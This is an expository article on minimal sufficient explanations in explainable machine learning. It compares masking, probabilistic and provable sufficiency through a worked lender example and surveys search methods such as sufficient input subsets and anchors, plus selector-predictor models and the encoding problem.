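# Minimal sufficient explanations and the limits of sparse explanations

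## What a minimal sufficient explanation is

A minimal sufficient explanation is a small part of a model's input that is enough, by itself, for the model to reach the same prediction. It may be two or three words of a film review, a few patches of a photograph, or a few entries in a loan application. Such explanations belong to explainable machine learning, in which researchers try to explain the outputs of systems, especially neural networks, that are too large or complicated to read directly. They are appealing because they are brief, so a person can learn something useful, such as that the words "not" and "bad" together determine a review's rating, without looking at a score for every word.

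A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a prediction $f(x)$, either a class such as "approve" or a number such as a star rating. The input has $n$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and a feature is one unit that an explanation can keep or leave out, such as a word, an image patch or a table entry. A *sufficient subset* is a set $S$ of features whose actual values are enough for the model to give the same prediction. All $n$ features are always sufficient, so the definition also needs a condition on size. A sufficient subset is *minimal* if no smaller set inside it is sufficient. It is *minimum* if no other sufficient subset has fewer features. Every minimum subset is minimal, but a minimal subset can have more features than a minimum one.

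### A lender with five features

Suppose a lender scores applicants on five yes-or-no features.

| Label | Feature | Points if present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Steady job | +3 |
| B | Savings | +2 |
| C | Guarantor | +2 |
| D | Long residence | +1 |
| E | Past default | −2 |

The lender's model approves anyone who scores 4 or more. One applicant has all five features, including the past default, so the score is $3+2+2+1-2=6$ and the model approves the applicant. Which of the five features are enough for that approval?

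Whether a subset $S$ of the features is enough depends on what happens to the other features. They can't be left blank, because a scoring formula needs a value for every feature, as do most neural networks. To test $S$, one builds a new input $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$, with the applicant's real values on $S$ and some other values $z$ on the remaining features $\bar S$, and checks the model's output. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts earlier methods by whether $z$ comes from a fixed baseline, random draws, or every value in some range, and each choice gives "enough" a different meaning.

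### Sufficient under masking

The cheapest choice is one fixed neutral value per feature, a mask or baseline $b$. A subset is *sufficient under masking* if

$$f(x_S; b_{\bar S}) = f(x).$$

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient takes one run of the model, with the other features replaced by neutral values. Choosing those values requires judgment. For text, a natural candidate is the special mask token that many language models see during training. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, preferred each feature's average value across the data. They found that masking with zeros changed predictions more than masking with averages did, which suggests that a zero can carry information of its own.

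For the lender, the obvious mask is 0 (feature absent), so the score of a masked application is the sum of the points for the features in $S$. Job and savings give 5, job and guarantor 5, job and residence 4, and savings and guarantor 4, so these four pairs reach the bar. Savings and residence give only 3, as do guarantor and residence, and no single feature is worth more than 3. The minimal sufficient subsets are therefore AB, AC, AD and BC. All four are also minimum, because no smaller subset is sufficient.

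### δ-sufficient

Instead of one neutral value, one can draw the other features at random from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and accept a subset if the prediction usually survives. In the form that Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give it, a subset $S$ is *δ-sufficient* if

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\right] \ge \delta.$$

(Some papers, the 2025 one by Bassan, Eliav and Gur among them, write the threshold as $1-\delta$, so that δ is the failure rate one is willing to tolerate.)

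Suppose the lender's other features, C, D and E, are each present or absent with probability 1/2, independently of one another. Their eight combinations are then equally likely. With A and B fixed, the applicant starts from 5 points, and the score drops below 4 only when there is no guarantor, no long residence and a default, which gives $5-2=3$. So fixing A and B preserves the approval with probability 7/8, or 87.5%.

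If only A is fixed, the other four features can combine in sixteen ways. In the eight combinations without a default, the applicant has 3 points and needs one more, which any of B, C or D supplies, so seven succeed. In the eight with a default, the applicant has 1 point and needs three more, which takes at least two of B, C and D, so four succeed. In total, 11 of the 16 combinations succeed, or 68.75%. A steady job by itself is therefore "enough" at δ = 0.65 but not at δ = 0.7.

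The distribution matters as much as the threshold. If only one applicant in ten has a past default, and the other features remain fair coins, AB rises to 97.5% and A alone to 83.75%, with no change in the model or the applicant. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) therefore argue in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* that the draws should follow the distribution of real data. Otherwise many of the tests run on improbable or impossible inputs, whose classification may be of little interest. They call the quantity on the left of the formula the *same-decision probability*, an older name for it.

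### Provably sufficient

The strictest version leaves nothing to chance. With $\mathbb{F}$ for the set of all allowed inputs, a subset is *provably sufficient* if

$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathbb{F}.$$

For the lender, we only need to check the worst case, in which every helpful feature outside $S$ is absent and the default is present. The helpful features in $S$ must then total at least 6 points to reach the threshold after the 2-point deduction for the default. No pair totals more than 5. Among the triples, ABC totals 7, ABD and ACD total 6, and BCD totals 5. The minimal provably sufficient subsets are therefore ABC, ABD and ACD. None of them includes the default, because the worst case already assumes it is present.

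If every allowed value has some probability of turning up, provable sufficiency is the same as δ-sufficiency with δ = 1, but the two are checked differently. *MiSS* (2026), a method for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, uses a probabilistic criterion because no finite number of queries to a black-box model can cover the infinitely many completions of a continuous input. A proof requires access to the model's inner workings. Even with access, researchers often limit $z$ to a small neighbourhood of the original input, which the definition in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) allows. A subset certified this way guarantees the prediction only under small changes to the other features, a much weaker guarantee than the lender's applicant gets from ABC.

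### Why the three answers differ

| Subset | Score, rest masked to 0 | Chance of approval, rest fair coins | Score in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 68.75% | 1 |
| AB | 5 | 87.5% | 3 |
| AC | 5 | 87.5% | 3 |
| AD | 4 | 87.5% | 2 |
| BC | 4 | 75% | 2 |
| BCD | 5 | 75% | 3 |
| ABE | 3 | 75% | 3 |
| ABC | 7 | 100% | 5 |
| ABD | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| ACD | 6 | 100% | 4 |

Masking to 0 deletes the default along with everything else. The real applicant loses 2 points for the default, but the masked applicant who keeps only AB loses none. The coins remove the default half of the time, and the worst case always includes it. Changing δ moves the result between the two extremes. At δ = 0.7 the minimal subsets are the four pairs from masking, and at δ = 0.9 they are the three triples from the proof.

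The minimal subsets under masking also depend on how the lender words its form. If the column read "clean credit record" instead of "past default", everyone would start from −2 and a clean record would restore the 2 points, so every applicant would get the same score as before. This applicant has a 0 in that column, so masking to 0 would leave the deduction in place, and the minimal subsets under masking would become ABC, ABD and ACD, the same as the provable ones. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, proved a general result behind this for monotone models, in which switching a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn a yes into a no. For a positive decision of such a model, the smallest subsets that preserve the decision when everything else is switched to 0 are also the smallest provably sufficient ones. A "past default" column makes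 the lender's model non-monotone, and the two kinds of subset differ.

The gap can be wide on real data. Shih and colleagues built a classifier that guesses the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, three yes-votes were enough to produce the same guess when all the other votes were set to "no", but the smallest provably sufficient subsets had nine votes.

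Masking also makes the explanation for any rejected applicant empty. An application with everything masked scores 0 and the model rejects it, so the empty set is already sufficient. Carter and colleagues accept this in their own method, which returns no subset for a decision that the model would also reach on the average input. They regard such a decision as a sort of default, for which it is hard to say which part of the input is responsible.

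"The same prediction" can also be defined more or less strictly. The lender example counts any approval as the same, whether the score is 4 or 8. If the masked application had to keep the score of 6 exactly, the minimal subsets would be ABD and ACD. Keeping only ABD, for instance, removes both the guarantor's +2 and the default's −2, which cancel out.

### Minimal without being minimum

At δ = 0.65 the lender has two minimal subsets of different sizes. A is sufficient, with 68.75%. BC is sufficient, with 75%, and it is minimal because savings alone or a guarantor alone gives only 56.25%. Only A is minimum, so a method that returned BC would be correct, but its explanation would be twice as long as necessary. *FAME* (2026), a method for neural networks, gives a three-feature example where $\{x_2, x_3\}$ is minimal even though $\{x_1\}$ is also sufficient. Most methods for neural networks look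 only for minimal subsets, because finding a minimum one is usually much harder.

Minimality is harder to check when adding a feature to a sufficient subset can make it insufficient. For example, AB passes at δ = 0.8 with a probability of 87.5%, but adding the applicant's past default lowers the probability to 75%, so ABE fails. This cannot happen with provable sufficiency, because fixing more features can only reduce the number of cases in which the prediction could change. To check that a provably sufficient subset is minimal, it is therefore enough to try removing each feature in turn. Under masking or random draws, this check can miss a smaller sufficient subset that is found only by removing several features at once.

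*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses a small rule that happens to show the problem. The rule returns "yes" when Z is present and X and Y are either both present or both absent. If all three are present and masking sets features to 0, removing any single feature changes the answer to "no", so the full set looks irreducible. But removing both X and Y leaves Z, which alone gives "yes". *DD-CAM* (2026), which masks the internal units of image models, calls subsets that pass the single-removal test "1-minimal", a label worth keeping separate from "minimal". *MiSS* assumes that adding features never destroys sufficiency, which would make the two equivalent. The lender's default is a counterexample to that assumption.

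### Attributions and necessary subsets

Two other kinds of explanation come up constantly alongside sufficient subsets. An *attribution* gives every feature a number for its share in the prediction. In the additive kind, the numbers sum to the difference between the prediction and the prediction on a baseline. The best-known attribution is the *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games. One adds the features to the baseline one at a time, notes how much the output changes when feature $i$ enters, and averages that change over all possible orders:

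$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output with only $S$ present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that no other additive attribution has three properties they consider desirable, among them that the numbers add up to the prediction and that a feature's number never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger.

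The lender's score is a plain sum, so the order in which features are added doesn't change their contributions. With a baseline of 0, the Shapley values are 3, 2, 2, 1 and −2. Against the average applicant of the coin-flip population, who scores 3, they are half as large, at 1.5, 1, 1, 0.5 and −1. Attributions therefore depend on what replaces missing features, just as sufficient subsets do. Unlike the minimal subsets above, they include the default, with a negative value.

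A *necessary subset*, also called a contrastive reason, is a set of features whose removal or change alters the prediction. Formally, some $z$ exists with $f(z_S; x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x)$. Removing the applicant's job lowers the score to 3, a rejection. Removing savings alone leaves 4, which still passes, but removing both savings and guarantor leaves 2, and removing residence with either of them leaves 3. The minimal necessary subsets are therefore A, BC, BD and CD.

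The minimal provably sufficient subsets ABC, ABD and ACD each share at least one feature with every necessary subset, and no smaller set does. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) shows that, in general, the minimal provably sufficient subsets are exactly the smallest-by-inclusion sets that share a feature with every minimal necessary subset, and that the same holds with the roles reversed. If $S$ shared no feature with some necessary subset, one could flip the prediction by changing that subset while keeping $S$ fixed, so $S$ would not be sufficient.

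### Where the idea comes from

The earliest source of the idea is logic. An *implicant* of a logical formula is a combination of facts that guarantees the formula is true, and a *prime implicant* is one that loses this guarantee if any fact is removed. Prime implicants have long been a basic tool in the theory of Boolean functions, and AI researchers used them to diagnose faults in devices well before Shih and colleagues applied them to classifiers in 2018, under the name "PI-explanations". Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, derived the same explanations from abduction, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation, and computed them for neural networks translated into systems of constraints. Darwiche and Hirth prefer the name "sufficient reason". They also define the *complete reason* for a decision as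 all its sufficient reasons joined with "or". For the lender's applicant, the complete reason is a steady job plus at least two of savings, guarantor and long residence. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) notes that "abductive explanation", "PI-explanation" and "sufficient reason" all mean the same thing.

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed justifying a model's output with a piece of the input text, which they called a *rationale*. A rationale must be short and must suffice for nearly the same prediction as the whole text. In their example, the rationale for a beer review's five-star rating for looks is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Their system learns to select rationales during training. Carter and colleagues extended the idea to models that are already trained, under the name *sufficient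 input subsets*. Their method only requires running the model on masked inputs.

The probabilistic version came in between. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an *anchor* as an if-then rule on a few features under which the model usually gives the same prediction. The rule's *coverage* is the share of inputs it applies to, and its *precision* is how often the model gives that prediction for those inputs. The paper's anchor for the review "This movie is not bad" is the words "not" and "bad", with a required precision of 95%. In the lender's coin-flip world, the rule "steady job and savings" has a precision of 87.5% and covers a quarter of applicants. Reaching 95% requires a third condition, such as a guarantor, which halves the coverage. An anchor can also state a range instead of an exact value. On data from the Lending Club website, one anchor for predicting a bad loan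 was a FICO credit score of 649 or less.

### The prediction and the reasons for it

All three formulas concern only the model's output, not how the model computed it. The lender's model added five numbers, and AB is a statement about two of them that is true under one convention for the other three. So a subset that preserves the prediction may not preserve the reasons for it.

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, construct a case in which a minimal sufficient subset includes a word that contributes nothing to the model's score on the full text. Their toy model rates the taste of a beer by matching each sentiment word in a review to the nearest aspect word, such as "taste" or "smell". When the review is "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", the taste score comes only from the first "amazing". If that word and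 "smell" are masked, "Tastes" becomes the nearest aspect word to the second "amazing", so the score stays the same. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" therefore form a minimal sufficient subset under masking.

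## Finding small subsets by masking and search

The lender's application has only 32 subsets of features, so one can check them all, but a 200-word review has more than $10^{60}$ subsets of words. Search methods therefore test only a tiny share of the subsets and may miss the smallest sufficient one.

Bassan and colleagues proved in 2025 that finding a minimum sufficient subset under masking is NP-complete for neural networks built from ReLU units, the standard kind. The worst-case running time of every known exact algorithm therefore grows faster than any polynomial in the input size. The problem is at least as hard with random draws instead of a fixed mask. For both definitions, it is also NP-hard to guarantee a subset within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the minimum size, for any $\epsilon > 0$. The full set of $n$ features is at most $n$ times the minimum size, so this leaves almost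 no room for a useful worst-case guarantee. A heuristic can still do well on the networks people train, though.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter and colleagues start from the full input and remove features. Their method needs a numerical output $f$, such as the probability of a class, and a threshold $\tau$ that $f$ must reach for the decision to count as the same. For the lender, $f$ is the score and $\tau$ is 4.

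A procedure called BackSelect tries masking each remaining feature, then permanently masks the one whose loss leaves the output highest. It repeats this until all the features are masked. It runs as follows on the lender's applicant.

| Unmasked features | Score | Score after masking each one | BackSelect masks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D, E | 6 | A: 3, B: 4, C: 4, D: 5, E: 8 | E |
| A, B, C, D | 8 | A: 5, B: 6, C: 6, D: 7 | D |
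| A, B, C | 7 | A: 4, B: 5, C: 5 | B (tied with C) |
| A, C | 5 | A: 2, C: 3 | C |
| A | 3 | A: 0 | A |

The procedure masks the past default first, because doing so raises the score. A second procedure, FindSIS, then starts from a fully masked input and restores features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches $\tau$. Restoring the job gives a score of 3, which is below $\tau$. Restoring the guarantor as well gives 5, so FindSIS returns AC. If the tie had been broken the other way, it would have returned AB.

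The full method, SIScollection, sets the returned subset aside and repeats both procedures on the remaining features, for as long as those features together still reach $\tau$. In one long beer review, it found three separate groups of words that each sufficed for a positive aroma rating. For the lender, it stops after returning AC, because savings, long residence and the past default total only 1. It leaves out the applicant's other three minimal pairs because they overlap with AC. AB and AD also contain the job, and BC also contains the guarantor. Carter and colleagues require the subsets to be disjoint to keep the computation manageable and the list short enough to read.

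They prove two propositions about the returned subsets. First, masking any single feature from a returned subset drops the output below $\tau$. Suppose instead that some feature could be masked without that drop. BackSelect always masks the feature whose removal leaves the output highest, so the next, smaller set of survivors would also have reached $\tau$, and FindSIS would have stopped there. Second, masking every subset in the collection at once changes the decision, as it does for the lender.

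Neither proposition guarantees that the collection is complete. Suppose long residence were worth 2 points and the method again returned AC first. Savings and long residence would total 4, enough for approval, and they don't overlap with AC. But the method tests them together with the past default, gets a total of 2, and stops without returning them.

The single-feature guarantee is also weaker than minimality. Darwiche and Hirth's rule requires Z and a match between X and Y. Masking any one of the three features gives "no", so the three tie as BackSelect's first choice to mask. If it masks X first, masking Y next restores the "yes", and the method correctly returns Z alone. If it masks Z first, no later step restores the "yes", and the method returns all three features.

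The lucky order shows why elimination runs to the end instead of stopping at the first failure. Carter and colleagues give a real example from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. As BackSelect masked the pixels of a 9, the network's confidence fell below the threshold of 0.7 and later rose back above it. Stopping at the first failure would have left a large part of the digit. The complete run found a much smaller set of pixels, from which the network still predicted a 9 with probability 0.704.

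For models that add up weighted features and pass the total through an increasing function, the method is exact. The first subset it returns consists of the features that raise the output most, and no other subset of that size gives a higher output. The lender's model is of this kind, so the pair found for it is certain to be minimum. For other models, support for the method is mostly empirical. Removing features from a nearly complete input captures their interactions, whereas adding features to an empty input can miss two that matter only as a pair. When Carter and colleagues instead ordered the features by standard attribution scores before applying FindSIS, the resulting subsets were significantly larger. Attribution lists cut to the same length as the method's own subsets often gave outputs well below the threshold.

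BackSelect needs $p$ model runs to choose the first of $p$ features, $p-1$ for the next, and so on, for a total of $p(p+1)/2$. The total is 15 for the lender and 307,720 for an MNIST digit of 784 pixels. Finding $k$ subsets takes on the order of $p^2k$ runs. The runs within each step are independent, so a graphics processor can do many of them at once, which reduces the waiting time but not the amount of computation.

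### Scaling up to photographs

A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 89,401 features, and finding one subset by trial masking would take about 4 billion runs of the model. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, replaced the trial maskings with gradients so that they could look for confident predictions that rest on meaningless pixels. Their version, Batched Gradient SIS, writes the masked image as $x \odot (1-M)$, where $M_i$ is 0 for a visible pixel and 1 for a masked one, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $M_i$ estimates how the output would change if pixel $i$ were masked, and one backward pass gives this estimate for every pixel. The algorithm masks the 100 pixels whose masking is estimated to leave the output highest, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. This takes about 900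 passes instead of 4 billion runs, and a batch of 32 photographs takes one to two minutes.

The subsets are still guaranteed to be sufficient under masking, because the last stage runs the real model on them. But they can be larger than those from the original method, for two reasons. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it may poorly predict the effect of removing a pixel entirely. The last stage also restores pixels in blocks of 100, even when fewer would suffice. The method requires access to the network's gradients, while the original requires only its outputs.

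Ties affect the search in real networks as well as in toy rules. On small CIFAR-10 images, the original method kept choosing pixels along the bottom border for one network, and the researchers traced this to how their code broke ties. A heatmap of the chosen pixels can therefore partly reflect the search rather than the network.

One can also use larger features. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divide each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patches. They black out or heavily blur all but a chosen set of patches, and count that set as sufficient if the network's confidence in its predicted class is still at least 90% of what it was on the whole image.

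Their main method is a *beam search*, which builds several candidate sets in parallel. An existing heatmap method first gives every patch a weight. The search starts with the $w$ heaviest patches, each as a separate set. It extends each set with each of the 15 heaviest patches that the set lacks, runs the network on all the results, and keeps the best $w$ sets. It repeats this until the sets are sufficient. On the lender's application, a search with $w = 2$ that started from A and B would score seven distinct pairs and keep AB and AC.

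With $w = 15$, each round of beam search takes up to 225 runs, so reaching a ten-patch set takes about 2,000, while backward elimination on 49 patches would take 1,225. However, beam search can return several overlapping subsets where SIScollection would return one. It depends on the heatmap, because it never tries a patch that ranks too low. Shitole and colleagues also tried every combination of the ten highest-weighted patches, but this search leaves out the other 39.

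Beam search found a sufficient set of ten or fewer patches for about 80% of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Taking patches in the order given by two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and I-GOS, achieved this for only about 50%. Beam search did better partly because it tests combinations of patches on the network instead of ranking patches individually.

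### Anchors

The anchors algorithm also builds upwards, but it tests candidates on random inputs instead of using a fixed mask. It starts from an empty rule, which applies to every input, and forms candidate rules by adding one condition at a time. To estimate the precision of a candidate $A$, it draws inputs that satisfy $A$, runs the model on them, and counts how often the prediction stays the same.

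Spending the same number of draws on every candidate would waste most of them on hopeless rules. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who wants to find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate is a machine, and one run of the model is a pull. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for every candidate's precision. It repeatedly samples the current leader and the rival with the highest upper limit, and stops when the rival's upper limit is at most a tolerance of 0.1 above the leader's lower limit. It then keeps sampling the winner until the interval lies entirely above or entirely below the required precision $\tau$. The aim is an anchor with

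$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{prec}(A) \ge \tau\right] \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error from having too few samples (the paper's own letter for it is δ). Ribeiro and colleagues use $\tau = 0.95$ and $\alpha = 0.05$.

In the lender's coin-flip population, the search picks A first. AB, AC and AD then tie at exactly 87.5%, so without the tolerance, no amount of sampling would separate them. The search picks one of these pairs, adds another of B, C and D to meet the target, and stops.

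A greedy version that keeps only one rule can never undo an early choice. Suppose only 45% of applicants had a steady job and the lender required a precision of 70%. The rule "savings and guarantor" would have a precision of 72.5% and cover 25% of applicants, more than any pair that includes the job. A greedy search would still begin with the job, so it would never find this rule. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search that keeps ten rules at each step, and they return the anchor with the highest coverage among those the search encounters. They also discard any rule whose coverage is below that of the best anchor so far, since adding conditions cannot increase coverage.

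The search always ends, because a rule that lists every feature of the input is trivially an anchor. Near a decision boundary, the anchor can include nearly every feature. When an income model gave one person a probability of only 0.57 of earning more than \$50,000, the anchor needed conditions on nine of the twelve features.

The precision bound depends on what the algorithm substitutes for the free features. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues draw the rest of the row from real data. For images, they paste another picture over the regions outside the anchor. For text, their paper describes replacing words with similar words of the same part of speech. But Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the official code by default replaces each word outside the anchor, independently with probability 1/2, with a token for an unknown word. An anchor's stated precision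 on text therefore usually describes documents in which about half of the other words are missing.

This sampling can make an anchor omit a word that the prediction depends on, because the review repeats that word. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive exactly when it contains both "very" and "good". The natural anchor has both words. If "very" occurs five times, the chance that sampling removes all five copies is $2^{-5}$, or about 3%. "Good" alone then has a precision of about 97%, and "very" drops out of the explanation. With four copies, the precision is 93.75%, which is below the target, so "very" stays. Lopardo and colleagues predicted this switch mathematically and then observed it in runs of the official code.

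To obtain such results, they analysed an idealised version that checks every possible anchor and prefers the shortest. It never includes a word that the model ignores, though the official code sometimes does. For linear text classifiers, they showed that the idealised version approximately picks the words with the largest positive weights, after scaling each weight by how rare the word is. They compared this prediction with the official code's anchors on three review datasets, measuring overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The overlap averaged 0.69, 0.35 and 0.32, and rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 for reviews on which the model's confidence was below 75%. When the model is very confident, many short rules pass the test and the code picks among them more or less at random, so the anchor it returns may be one of many that would have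 served as well.

### Optimised masks

A 2017 method by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi gives each part of an image a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the values together by gradient descent, rather than stepping through subsets. It weighs the size of the masked area against the drop in the class score. Carter and colleagues point out that this looks for a small region whose removal changes the decision. The method therefore searches for a necessary subset, which may not be sufficient for the prediction by itself. They also warn that the objective can produce artefacts, because an optimiser that can shape the mask freely can find a strange pattern that lowers the class score instead of a region that is important to the prediction.

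### Costs and failure rates

Bassan and colleagues compared the three approaches on ordinary image classifiers, with a limit of ten minutes per image. They kept the chosen pixels fixed and used an attack that altered every other pixel by a small amount (at most 0.12) to try to change the prediction. The last column gives the share of images whose prediction did not change.

| Images | Method | Pixels in subset | Seconds per image | Prediction held |
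| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Anchors | 9.0% | 0.11 | 97.5% |
| MNIST | Sufficient input subsets | 2.4% | 4.3 | 98.1% |
| MNIST | Optimised masks | 40.4% | 1.1 | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Anchors | 20.9% | 0.8 | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sufficient input subsets | 0.9% | 195 | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Optimised masks | 60.7% | 14.6 | 92.4% |
| ImageNet | Anchors | 20.3% | 119 | 88.9% |
| ImageNet | Sufficient input subsets | 0.15% | 262 | 77.3% |
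| ImageNet | Optimised masks | 79.0% | 267 | 90.9% |

On the two harder collections, the smallest subsets withstood the attack least often, as expected, because they leave more pixels for the attack to change. An optimised mask that keeps 79% of a photograph is robust but explains very little. The last column measures robustness to this kind of attack, which none of the three methods guarantees or was designed to provide.

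The ranking of the methods changes with the test. When Bassan and colleagues set the other pixels of MNIST digits to zero, the prediction held for 46% of the sufficient input subsets, 16% of the anchors and 17% of the optimised masks. Sufficient input subsets pass by construction under the mask and threshold used to find them, so the 46% presumably reflects a mismatch between the search and the test. On film reviews, when a mask token replaced the other words, sufficient input subsets passed 98% of the time and anchors 40%. When random words replaced them, both passed 89% of the time. Anchors used about 1% of the words in a review, compared with 23% for sufficient input subsets, but the search for anchors ran out of time on a fifth of the reviews. On a task with pairs of sentences, neither method passed more than 50% of the time on either test.

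Anchors can also miss a probabilistic target. Wang and colleagues asked for a precision of 0.95 on images of the digits 3 and 5, but the anchors' same-decision probability averaged only 0.66. This is consistent with the bound, which covers only the algorithm's own way of filling in the missing pixels. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) studies models that predict the next step in a business process. On each dataset, fewer than 20% of the anchors passed a check for sufficiency. On one dataset, only about one case in 24 received a sufficient anchor within ten minutes.

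The speed of the Anchors algorithm has improved more than its reliability. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) observe in *MAnchors* that the algorithm spends most of its time sampling and that similar inputs tend to need similar rules. Their version stores each input with an intermediate rule that has reached a precision of only about 80% and so still applies widely. For a new input, it retrieves the rule of the most similar stored input and replaces the rule's features with the closest ones in the new input, so a rule about "best" in one review may become a rule about "nice" in another. It then continues the normal search until the rule's precision reaches 95%.

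This shortcut reduced the average time per explanation from 513 seconds to 59, and the number of samples by 87%, for sentiment predictions by Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. For a random forest on the same task, the time fell from 32 seconds to 19, and for an image classifier from 61 to 32. The reduction is largest when each run of the model takes a lot of computation, which is also when the original algorithm is least practical. The shortcut makes the Llama anchors slightly longer, at 5.4 words on average instead of 4.3, and reduces their coverage from 10% to 9%. Precision stayed almost the same in the experiments, but Yu and colleagues set the accepted risk of error to 0.6, where Ribeiro and colleagues had used 0.05. With that setting, the formal bound guarantees 95% precision with a probability of only 40%.

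## Models trained to name the features they use

Searching for a sufficient subset of features starts from scratch on every input and can take minutes on a photograph. A network can instead learn to output a subset along with its prediction, so that an explanation takes a single run. But training then shapes the explanation as well as the prediction, and the subset can encode the answer without including the evidence for it.

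### A selector and a predictor

The rationale system that Lei and colleagues built in 2016 consists of two networks. The *selector* reads the whole text and chooses which words to keep. The *predictor* sees only those words and predicts the rating. Training rewards the pair for accurate predictions and charges a price for every word kept. If $S$ is the set of features that the selector keeps for input $x$, and $y$ is the correct answer, the two networks together maximise the average over the training data of

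$$\log q(y \mid x_S) - \lambda |S|,$$

where $q(y \mid x_S)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct answer and $\lambda$ is the price of a feature. Lei and colleagues also charge for every switch between kept and dropped words, which favours whole phrases over scattered words. The selector needs no examples of good rationales, because it learns what to keep from the effect on the predictor's accuracy.

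*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) treats two well-known successors as versions of this objective. L2X (2018) limits the number of features it keeps to a maximum the user sets in advance, while INVASE (2019) penalizes each feature it keeps and lets the number vary. Either method can also explain an existing model if it is trained to reproduce that model's predictions instead of the correct answers.

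The selector sees all the features, and its choice of which to keep also gives the predictor information. The kept features are therefore not guaranteed to be the reasons for the decision, even though the predictor never sees the dropped ones. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, states the opposite, that the design "guarantees that the selected features are truly the reason" for the decision.

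### Hiding the answer in the selection

Suppose a selector and a predictor learn to copy the lender's decisions. The selector computes the decision from all five features, then keeps the residence column if the lender approves the applicant and nothing otherwise. The predictor outputs "approve" whenever it receives a residence entry, whether that entry is "yes" or "no". Together they reproduce every decision while keeping at most one feature. But an applicant who has a job, savings and a guarantor and has just moved house would get "long residence: no" as the reason for approval. Even a "yes" in that column is poor evidence of approval, since in the coin-flip population the lender approves exactly half of the applicants with a long residence.

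This is called *encoding*, and the training objective favours it. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the answer, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best-scoring pair keeps at most one feature. When the answer is uncertain, the selector can use different combinations of features to signal different probabilities. They also observed encoding in practice, when L2X learned to classify MNIST digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel out of 784. The selector identified the digit and signalled it to the predictor through the position of the pixel.

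In a milder version, the explanation leaves out features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain, where doctors use a blood test for troponin, which rises when the heart is injured, to decide whether to look next at heart imaging or a chest X-ray. A selector can read the troponin value and keep only the relevant image, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from which image it receives. The explanation then omits troponin, although it affects every prediction. In three synthetic tasks, a feature of this kind should have been selected for every input, but L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%.

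A strange rationale is not always a code. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) shows a beer review for which the basic select-then-predict model selected words about taste as the rationale for a positive appearance rating. Beers that look good tend to taste good, so words about taste help to predict the appearance rating. The rationale may accurately report what the predictor used, but the predictor relied on words about the wrong aspect of the beer.

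### Tests for encoding

Running an ordinary model on only the selected features can be an unreliable way to check a selection, because the model has never seen inputs with features hidden and its outputs on them can be erratic. A test called ROAR therefore retrains the model on the masked inputs, but the retrained model can learn to infer the label from the positions of the removed features. As *Don't be fooled* (2023) also argues, retraining can then give high scores to methods that signal the label through those positions.

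Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, trains an evaluator on random masks. Each feature stays visible with probability 1/2, regardless of the input, so the mask contains no information and the evaluator can learn only from the visible values. Given enough data and training, it learns the true probability of each answer given any subset of features. For the lender, it would estimate the chance of approval at 50% given "long residence: yes" and 31% given "long residence: no". These estimates would not support the approvals that the selector and predictor had jointly produced.

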